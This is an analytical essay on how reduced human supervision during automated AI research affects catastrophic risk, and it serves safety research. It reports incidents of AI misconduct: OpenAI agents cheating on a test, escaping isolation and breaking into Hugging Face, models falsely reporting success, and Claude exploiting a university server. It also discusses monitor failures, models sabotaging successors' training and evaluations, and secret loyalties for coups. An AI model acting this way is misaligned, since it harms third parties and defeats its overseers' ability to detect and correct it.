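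The formula also limits how much risk a pure multiplier can produce. If supervision vanished altogether, c would be zero and the total would be 7%, the sum of the hazard rates. So anyone who believes that unsupervised AI development would be far more dangerous than its known hazards must also believe either that s is greater than zero or that the hazard rates would rise without supervision.

Using one catch rate for all three hazards is a simplification, because a misaligned system or a malicious employee might try to hide, while a bug doesn't. If supervision caught 99% of accidents, 90% of misuse and only 50% of misalignment, the total would be about 2.2%, and misalignment would account for two percentage points of it. A company that measured its catch rate on ordinary bugs would therefore learn little about its catch rate for misalignment, which matters most.

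### Why more layers of review may not help

Companies try to keep the miss rate down by layering several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this as defence in depth. If one layer fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone.

The value of a second layer depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two layers misses one dangerous error in ten. If their failures are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

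Now suppose that both layers are usually very good but share a weakness. In normal times each misses 2% of errors. A tenth of the time they are both in a bad state, perhaps because a deadline is hurrying everyone or because the error is of a kind that neither can recognise, and then each misses 82%. Considered alone, each layer still misses one error in ten:

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 82%) = 10%

But the chance that both miss the same error is

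(0.9 × 2% × 2%) + (0.1 × 82% × 82%) ≈ 6.8%

So nearly seven times as many errors get through as when the layers are independent. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would only reduce the share of errors that get through to about 5.5%, whereas three independent layers would let through 0.1%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each one misses 10% whether or not they share a weakness. To find the problem, a company would have to run all the layers on the same errors and count how often they fail together.

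AI reviewers are likely to have this kind of weakness. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what would happen if AI agents took over the research meant to show that the next generation of models is safe. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Even so, agents often share weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), data and training methods, so they tend to be wrong about the same things. Such agents might write ten papers that all conclude a new model is safe but rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work. Someone who treated these as ten independent results would be far too confident that the model is safe.

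A human reviewer at the end of the chain may not be independent of the AI layers either. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones people don't spot. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague probably wouldn't, and reviewers aren't used to looking for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which tips off the model being tested.

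Their argument is mostly theoretical. They note that many errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch, and they have no measurement of how often AI reviewers fail together. Human experts share blind spots too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. An all-human chain of review would also have a bad state, and nobody knows whether an AI chain's would be worse.

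OpenAI has taken one precaution against it. Diario TI's Spanish-language news story *OpenAI* explains that lightweight classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to a reviewer model. They also pass on a random 5% of the activity that did not look suspicious, so that the reviewer model has a chance to find what they overlook. This doesn't help with errors that the reviewer model can't recognise, and the agents that investigate further are also AI models.

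### How automation could lower the catch rate

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) state the multiplier reading clearly in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries. They expect competition to push companies to hand most software research to AI agents. Without precautions, they argue, this could reduce effective oversight and make it harder to identify accidents, misuse or misalignment. The harm itself would come from misaligned agents or from people such as rogue employees. In the formula, those are the sources of h, and automation increases the risk by lowering c.

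Clymer and colleagues wanted precautions in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. By their definition, a company reaches that point when it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, so the company may well have passed that point.

They also describe hazards that lower their own catch rate, which the simple version of the formula leaves out. A misaligned agent might falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report harmful behaviour when its job is to evaluate another model. The formula still holds if c for misalignment is the chance of catching a system that is working against the people checking it. Tests that use honest mistakes would overestimate that chance.

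In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) think the volume of AI output will overwhelm people much sooner than the complexity that researchers have long worried about. If agents produce five times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets a fifth of the attention, even if every line is easy to follow. More output probably also means a larger number of dangerous errors. If h also rose fivefold, the catch rate would have to rise from 90% to 98% to keep the risk the same.

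For evidence, Bodkin and colleagues looked at leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line, and the number of comments per line was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. This evidence is suggestive, but comments are only a rough measure of attention. Reviewers might leave fewer because the code has improved, and volunteers on open-source projects may not work like employees at Anthropic or OpenAI.

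Relying on AI may also weaken reviewers' skills. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those who didn't. On average, they didn't work significantly faster either. If the same is true of AI researchers, automation reduces both the chance that anyone checks the work and the chance that they recognise an error. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

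Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so they want auditors to test whether staff understand what they approve. Their conclusion is a little too strong, since someone who doesn't understand a change can still delay it or ask for a second opinion. But that person is unlikely to catch an error that can't be seen without understanding the change.

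There is also less time to catch a flaw in the research than it may seem. Once the flaw is in a trained model, removing it can mean training the model again, and it may no longer be detectable. In the formula, a flaw that a reviewer would have found a month later therefore counts as missed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented test of this account is the incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began with agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. Many had already found the correct answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring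 also checked how they had got it, so they carried on for days without improving their scores.

This was misalignment, because the agents pursued a high score in ways their developers did not intend. It also counts as a hazard under the removal test, because we can describe it without mentioning supervision. If the agents had stopped when they got stuck, the lack of monitoring would have harmed nobody.

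Supervision failed at each step. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. They closed the security holes they had found, wiped the board without realising it, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

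On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the main findings of OpenAI's technical report was that the company didn't know about this. OpenAI's security monitoring first raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in. Hugging Face had already caught the intruder by then. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

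Closer supervision would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, staff needed about two and a half hours to stop a run after they started looking at the alert, so 30 hours should have been enough. The alert would have come too late to prevent the escape, but if someone had acted on the warning in May, the agents might never have got that far.

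The replay probably makes the monitors look somewhat better than they would have been. OpenAI ran it, and had already used lessons from the incident to make its monitors more sensitive to this sort of behaviour. The outside check was also limited. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed warning in May comes from the company itself.

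Some of the missing safeguards would have lowered the hazard rate h instead of raising the catch rate c. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to break into computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold. Cutting h to a hundredth reduces risk as much as going from no supervision to a catch rate of 99%. Lowering h also matters for the future. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the incident think better security controls alone will not prevent similar ones as agents become more capable.

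The incident doesn't fit the formula perfectly, because supervision might also have affected the hazard rate. During one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts at complex cheating became more common, and the training rewarded them. Someone watching that run closely might have stopped the habit from forming.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR later found gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents, and that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its working safeguards. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations, including the kind of test in which the incident began.

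### The false police tip

Anthropic's incidents were less serious, and some began with ordinary mistakes. On 9 October 2026 the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including several that belonged to government agencies. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes the strangest case. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form.

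The tip came from someone who supposedly remembered seeing a person matching the description near a street named on the page, though the page had not described a suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, this was an accident that began when people wrote incomplete instructions.

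Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them. So the harm was slight, but not because of Anthropic's supervision.

Reading the transcript sooner would only have shortened the episode, because the police had the tip as soon as the model submitted it. To prevent the tip, someone would have had to notice the gap in the instructions beforehand, or a filter would have had to hold back the form. In general, reviewing transcripts after the model has acted can prevent a catastrophe that builds up over days, as at Hugging Face, but not one that a single action completes.

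Other cases in the same report had different causes. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of another form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. That also looks like an accident. In a third case, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool and used a security flaw to run commands on the university's server and finish its calculations. This is closer to misalignment and resembles the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

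Anthropic has since built tools that detect and block such actions automatically. In a test, they stopped all the reported cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That suggests real-time supervision could have prevented them all, though known actions are easier to block. The company also found that some of its training had rewarded models for working around restrictions, and it is removing or correcting those exercises.

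The incidents at both companies support the multiplier reading up to a point. Each started with misalignment or an accident, and poor supervision let it continue or go unnoticed. But none came close to a catastrophe, and these are only the incidents that somebody found. They also can't show that s is zero. If AI development were slowly drifting in a direction no one had chosen, there might be no single event to report.

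### Whether automation could improve supervision

Automation doesn't have to lower the catch rate in the formula. If AI reviewers raised it from 90% to 95%, handing them the work would halve the risk. Chan and colleagues list the extensive logs and constant monitoring that AI makes possible, and they compare the change to the arrival of higher-level programming languages. Few programmers now read the machine instructions that their code turns into, yet they can write more complex software than their predecessors, and it still does roughly what they intend. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI agents lack the long record of reliability of the software that translates programmers' code.

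The strength of this argument depends on what we compare AI review with. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people read 5% of agents' work and recognise 80% of the dangerous errors in it, while an AI monitor reads everything but recognises only 60%. People alone would notice 4% of all the dangerous errors and the monitor would notice 60%, so the monitor would be a much better safeguard despite missing more of the errors in what it reads. But if people used to read everything, they noticed 80%, and replacing them with the monitor would double the miss rate from 20% to 40%. Automation can therefore improve on what today's staff could manage alone and still leave a company less safe than when people did the work themselves.

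AI can clearly check far more transcripts than people can. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had found them by reviewing its past transcripts. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's safety reviewers read 50 transcripts a week on its main platform, and at that rate the search would have taken people more than 180,000 years.

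But a search like this finds incidents after they have happened. The speed of detection matters more for prevention, and it has improved a great deal. OpenAI's first alarm came eight days after the break-in in July, but in September its monitors flagged an escape within 15 minutes. Anthropic has gone further with a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. A classifier for escapes would probably not have stopped the false police tip, though, because the model was allowed to be on that website.

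It is less clear that AI systems make fewer serious mistakes than people. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI companies' own tests of models from earlier in 2026. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Newer models may behave better, but such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and companies keep giving their agents harder tasks.

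Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. Much of it relies on reading a model's reasoning, and a model that plans to cheat is easier to catch if it writes the plan down. Chan and colleagues note in their paper on an intelligence explosion that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

This evidence covers how much the monitors read, how fast they react and what they have caught, but the catch rate also depends on what they miss. Chan and colleagues, in the March paper, propose two ways to find that out. A company could direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether its normal oversight detects it. It could also study defects that were eventually found, to work out how long each had gone undetected and whether people or AI had reviewed it. The second method would leave out defects that were never found, so it would tend to overestimate the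 catch rate.

The catch rate at both companies has probably risen since the summer for the kinds of misbehaviour that caused trouble in 2026. The published evidence does not show whether it has risen or fallen for kinds that nobody has seen yet.

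## When unsupervised systems build their successors

The error-correction account treats the hazard rate h as a given, assuming that supervision affects how many dangerous errors are caught but not how many occur. That is reasonable as long as a company's models don't help build the next ones. Once they do, a flaw that supervisors miss in one model can shape the next, so the hazard rate starts to depend on how good past supervision was.

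### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues call this process a "misalignment cycle". It begins when a company gives research work to a misaligned model without knowing that it is misaligned. Testing may not prevent this. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as one called Hacker-Opus. The cycle then has four steps:

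1. The model influences the training of its successor. It could tamper with the training data, or with the reward model (a program that scores a model's answers during training). It could also slow down research meant to reduce misalignment.
2. The successor inherits the flaw or comes with a back door.
3. The old model helps to evaluate the new one and sabotages the tests, so the company doesn't find out.
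4. The company puts the successor to work on research with too few safeguards. The successor is more capable, which makes it more dangerous and harder to check, and the cycle starts again.

The more decisions a company hands over to AI agents, the more ways they have to undermine safety work. An agent that sets research priorities could steer the company towards model designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. Reviewers would then have to judge why the agent chose a goal as well as how it pursued it.

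An unsupervised system may need to tamper with only a small share of the training data to make its successor dishonest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". This cycle is still a forecast. The misaligned agents that Pistillo and colleagues cite tried to break into websites and other companies' systems, not to corrupt a successor.

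### How missed flaws raise the hazard rate

To include inheritance in the formula, we can give each generation of models its own hazard rate. An error that has already caused a catastrophe may leave no next generation to inherit it, so the flaws that matter here are small or dormant. For simplicity, suppose that supervision misses them as often as it misses catastrophic errors. Then

next generation's h = b + k × (1 − c) × this generation's h

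The first term, b, is the hazard rate from new errors, which would exist even if a model inherited nothing. The inheritance factor, k, is the amount of hazard the next generation inherits per unit of uncorrected hazard. Flaws persist unchanged if k is 1, grow if k is above 1 and fade if k is below 1.

The table uses made-up values of 1% for b and 2 for k. The first generation inherits nothing.

| Generation | Hazard rate (90% catch rate) | Risk (90% catch rate) | Hazard rate (50% catch rate) | Risk (50% catch rate) |
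|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.20% | 0.12% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.24% | 0.12% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.12% | 4% | 2.0% |
| All four | | 0.47% | | 5.0% |
| All four with h constant at 1% | | 0.40% | | 2.0% |

Lowering the catch rate from 90% to 50% makes the miss rate five times as high. If the hazard rate were constant, every generation would therefore be five times as risky. With inheritance, the fourth generation's hazard rate is also 3.2 times as high, so that generation is about 16 times as risky (5 × 3.2 = 16).

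The catch rate may also fall as models become more capable. If it were 90%, 80%, 65% and then 50% over the four generations, the fourth would be about ten times as risky as the first, because the miss rate would have risen fivefold and the hazard rate would have doubled.

The hazard rate levels off if k × (1 − c) is below 1, because each generation then passes on less hazard than it had. In the example, the rate settles at 1.25% when the catch rate is 90%. When the catch rate is 50%, k × (1 − c) is exactly 1, so the hazard rate climbs by one percentage point per generation. Below 50%, it would climb faster with each generation until a catastrophic error was almost certain.

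If k is below 1, however, the hazard rate levels off at b ÷ (1 − k), even without supervision. That is twice b if k is 0.5 and ten times b if k is 0.9. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether flaws grow from one generation to the next.

### Research errors without sabotage

In the misalignment cycle, a model works against the company. Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble even if no model does this. They imagine a chain in which Agent 0 helps show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. At each link, the company needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that agent will do safety research too, the company must also estimate whether people will be able to check its work well enough to assess the agent after it.

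Some of this work is easy to check, such as whether code runs. But nobody can safely measure how a very capable model would behave when it has the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how well the results apply to the model they care about. Experts often disagree about these judgements and can be wrong in the same direction.

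Training agents to win human approval makes these errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognise 90. Training that penalises every error they notice might remove those 90 and leave the other ten. The research would then have a tenth as many errors, but reviewers would catch none of them, down from 90%. The same ten errors would still get past the reviewers, who would now have more reason to trust the agent.

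Having more agents check the work may not help much, since agents that share weights tend to share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start inventing the measures of alignment that later research tries to improve. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it. A successor could therefore inherit an error through the research, even if the model that made it had no bad intentions and never touched the successor's training data.

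In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such errors because later experiments fail. This works well in physics and less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot safely rely on failed experiments to reveal errors, because the failed experiment might be the release of a misaligned system. They hope that small increases in capability between generations would let the previous agent solve each new problem, but small increases don't help if nobody knows that the last assessment was wrong.

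Lermen (2026) adds in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation favours capabilities research over alignment research. An agent can try thousands of ways to raise a coding score and immediately measure which ones work. No comparable score measures whether a model would deceive people. If Lermen is right, the difficulty of checking models will grow faster than researchers' ability to check them.

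### Whether flaws grow, persist or fade

Several groups have studied inheritance by repeatedly training models on their own outputs. The most worrying results are in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). In self-distillation, a model learns to answer without a hint the way it would with one. The updated model then generates the training answers for the next round.

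The researchers started with 20 harmful requests that two open models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, either refused or answered safely. The hint was the word "Excellent", which didn't make the original models more likely to help with harmful requests. After repeated rounds, Phi-4 complied with 94% of the harmful requests in a separate test, up from 26%, and Qwen3 with 97%, up from 31%. The models did no worse at mathematics or following instructions, so a company that checked only capabilities would have missed the change.

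Qwen3 also became more compliant when a simulated user praised its answers, which were refusals at first. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55%. Harmless requests chosen at random did not make the models less safe, but the researchers found particular harmless requests that did. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest they tested. The researchers suspect that the hint slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where safety training has much of its effect, and that each round amplifies the change.

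These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers reported the round with the highest combined score on two safety tests, leaving out rounds in which more than 5% of the answers were nonsense. Complying with a harmful request is also very different from sabotaging a successor. And even fairly basic supervision could catch this flaw, since anyone who had repeated the safety test between rounds would have seen it.

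Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) got more reassuring results in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on text from the previous one. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Small changes could reverse the result. In one case, the optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but nearly disappeared when it was trained on 26. Amplification also tended to degrade the writing, and one model eventually produced little except good-luck emojis.

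But traits reliably grew when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model, teaching it each time to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. The writing also deteriorated less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept training the same model too, which may help explain why their results look so different from those of Roe and colleagues' other experiments. In the formula, k seems to be above 1 in some kinds of continual training and usually no higher than 1 when each generation starts afresh.

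A flaw passed from one model to its successors can persist for many generations even as it weakens. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, and repeated this for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time, the next generation 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%. After the first step, the preference lost only about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation.

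Neither the data nor the models' behaviour would necessarily have revealed this. A person reading the training data would have seen only numbers. When the researchers removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the preference on all 20 test questions. Adding that internal difference to the original model made it mention owls in about a fifth of its answers. These rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues picked two of their three chains for having first models that produced plenty of usable numbers. A liking for owls is harmless, but a company could wrongly conclude from a model's answers that a flaw had disappeared.

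The kind of flaw also matters. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models various flaws and then trained them to agree with themselves, for example across different versions of a question. Across 602 runs using seven methods, reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, usually became less common. So did emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. But sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, usually got worse and fell in only a quarter of the runs.

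Africa and Mani think this is because cheating takes many forms, while sycophancy is much the same every time. Training for consistency removes erratic behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. They did not test scheming, but expect it to be stable. If so, scheming may be both the flaw people are least likely to catch and among the most likely to survive. However, their experiments covered only one round of training, and the effect on sycophancy almost vanished in models that had already been trained on human feedback.

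Supervisors may have to improve in more than one way to keep up. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models alignment as an evolutionary process in which populations of AI systems pass on their traits. Combining better evaluators with tests that adapted over time was the only approach that significantly improved all three outcomes, including the share of deceptive beliefs. As a simulation, this is weaker evidence than the training experiments.

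### Inherited flaws in commercial models

The clearest commercial example is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The habit got worse in GPT-5.4, and the company traced it to the training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked, the personality's reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

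The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which training rewarded mentions of the creatures, models mentioned them more often, and some of the models' outputs became training data. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and also removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions.

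The flaw spread much as in the misalignment cycle, from a reward signal through training data to a successor, although no model was trying to do anything wrong. People noticed the goblins early because the word is conspicuous, but they took months to find the cause, and by then the next model was in development. A slight tendency to overstate safety test results would be much harder to notice.

Anthropic made a training mistake that could have weakened supervision. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought (a model's written reasoning) to the reward function during training. If rewards depend on the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. The error went unnoticed for a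 long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. The fault was in the development process, so it affected several models without being passed from one to another.

So far, serious misalignment shows no sign of growing steadily from one commercial model to the next. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported about the same low rate of misaligned behaviour as in the previous model, with increases in a few areas, such as the ability to conceal sabotage. This looks more like persistence than growth, but it compares only two successive models and can't include flaws that the tests missed.

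### Losing the ability to repair faults

Supervision also keeps people in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because its operators lose their skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite a modern parallel, a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues which found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less, were less mentally engaged and felt less ownership of the result. Debugging, which people need to repair faults, was among the skills that suffered in Shen and Tamkin's experiments.

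None of these studies followed experienced AI researchers over several years, so the size of the effect inside a company is unknown. Some staff do describe it, including an Anthropic employee who said that "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

People also tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first few results are correct, as Lermen points out. If agents make few obvious mistakes, their supervisors get little practice at finding subtle ones and could then catch a smaller share of the errors that matter most.

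When a model turns out to be flawed, a company can now go back to an earlier model, train again or pause. Lermen worries about an "unrecoverable alignment failure", in which a misaligned system is capable enough to resist correction and replacement, so that none of these options is available. But lost expertise could make all three harder well before that:

- Going back to an earlier model only helps if that model is clean. If a flaw found in the fourth generation entered in the first, going back one step would leave it in place, and someone has to be able to tell.
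- Training again would reproduce the flaw unless someone has found its cause, as OpenAI eventually did with the goblins.
- A pause requires people who can carry on without the agents, or a company willing to stop work until it has such people.

Poor supervision now can therefore lower the formula's catch rate later. A company that resumed human review after several years without it might not regain its old catch rate, because the reviewers would no longer know what to look for.

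AI can make up for some of the lost expertise. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that mentioned goblins with answers that didn't, which helped it find the faulty reward, and the investigation produced new tools for checking its models. Using AI this way has an advantage over searching by hand, but it is less reassuring if the tool comes from the same line of models as the fault.

### A growing multiplier or the deciding factor

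Someone who sees lost oversight as a multiplier can point out that the cycle needs an initial flaw. If b is zero and the first model has no flaws, the hazard rate stays at zero in every generation, however large k is and however little anyone supervises. On this view, lost oversight helps flaws spread but doesn't create the first one, so it multiplies risk through both the miss rate and the hazard rate, and the separate term s is still zero.

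The obvious reply is that b is never zero. OpenAI accidentally rewarded goblins, and Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward function. Every company that trains models will make mistakes like these, so the mistakes can't explain why one company's models become dangerous and another's do not, but differences in supervision might. Similarly, if travellers regularly bring measles into a country, the vaccination rate largely determines whether there is an epidemic, even though only the virus can infect anyone.

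The removal test supports the multiplier reading if we hold every other hazard at zero throughout. If we remove only the hazards present at the start, they can return, as they did when Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them. But a training method caused this change, and we can describe that method without mentioning supervision, so the resulting risk belongs to misalignment rather than to s.

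So the misalignment cycle doesn't justify a separate entry for lost oversight, but it does show that the simple multiplier model can badly underestimate the risk. In the four-generation example, lowering the catch rate to 50% while keeping the hazard rate at 1% would give a total risk of 2% instead of 5%. Because of the cycle, aligning one generation of models would not make it safe to stop checking how they build the next.

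How much the loss of supervision affects the outcome depends largely on k, which a company could try to measure. It could plant a small, harmless flaw in a model, build the next few generations with its normal methods, and ask reviewers not to correct the flaw. Researchers would then measure the flaw in each generation by examining both the models' internals and their behaviour. They would need to test several kinds of flaw, because a hidden goal may not spread the way a liking for owls does. They would also need to run a second chain with no planted flaw to see how often new ones appear.

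If planted flaws faded quickly, losing supervision would raise the hazard rate by a limited amount, and the multiplier account would need only a small correction. If they persisted, the hazard rate would level off under any steady supervision but keep rising without it. If they grew, the hazard rate would rise faster and faster unless supervision caught at least a minimum share of them, and the people who call supervision the deciding factor would be right in practice. The published experiments have mixed results, and they use small open models in simplified settings. A company's own pipeline mixes many sources of data and tests models along the way, so its k could be higher or lower than in any of these experiments.

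## When people are no longer needed as a check on power

The best candidates for a separate term s above zero are cases where AI systems follow their instructions and the harm comes from the absence of the people they have replaced. In the misalignment cycle, by contrast, harm requires something to go wrong with a model. In one version of these cases, a few people seize power because they no longer need anyone else's help. In another, companies and governments gradually stop serving people they no longer depend on, without anyone seizing power.

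### Staff who can say no

Anyone who wants to break the law on a large scale usually needs help, and the helpers can refuse, leak the plan or report it. The Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB were among those who tried to oust the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. But the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

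Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to nobody else. The leaders of an AI project could give their models a secret loyalty, so that a military robot, for example, passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

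Of these routes, secret loyalty depends most directly on who supervises AI development. To plant a secret loyalty in a model today, someone would have to change the training data or the rewards, get the change past reviewers, and hide it from the people who test the model. Several teams would have a chance to notice. If AI agents write the code, review it and run the tests, perhaps only the person instructing them needs to know. The loyalty could then pass to later models, as other planted flaws might.

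Chan and colleagues raise the same concern in the March paper. If automation leaves radically fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks from inside or outside the company. They describe this as a loss of oversight at the level of society, which is different from the oversight gap inside a company. If a chief executive understood every step of AI development and could stop any of them, the executive would have excellent oversight of the AI, but nobody would oversee the executive, and more or better review on the executive's behalf would not change that.

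Staff also tell outsiders what is happening inside a company. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months and said on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of such an outcome within ten years at more than 10%. Calls for a slowdown and for tighter human oversight have since grown. Neither man was reporting a plot, but a company that used AI agents for the same work would have fewer people who could speak out about anything.

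### More attempts as well as fewer refusals

Losing these people makes a plot more likely to succeed, and makes others more likely to attempt one. Suppose each person a plot needs has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, and one objector is enough to stop it. If the plot needs n people, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95^n. Most would-be plotters don't start something they expect to fail, so the chance of an attempt should rise as n falls. The figures for attempts below are made up.

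| People the plot needs | Chance that someone tries | Chance that nobody objects | Risk of a successful plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 30 | 5% | 21% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% | 6% |

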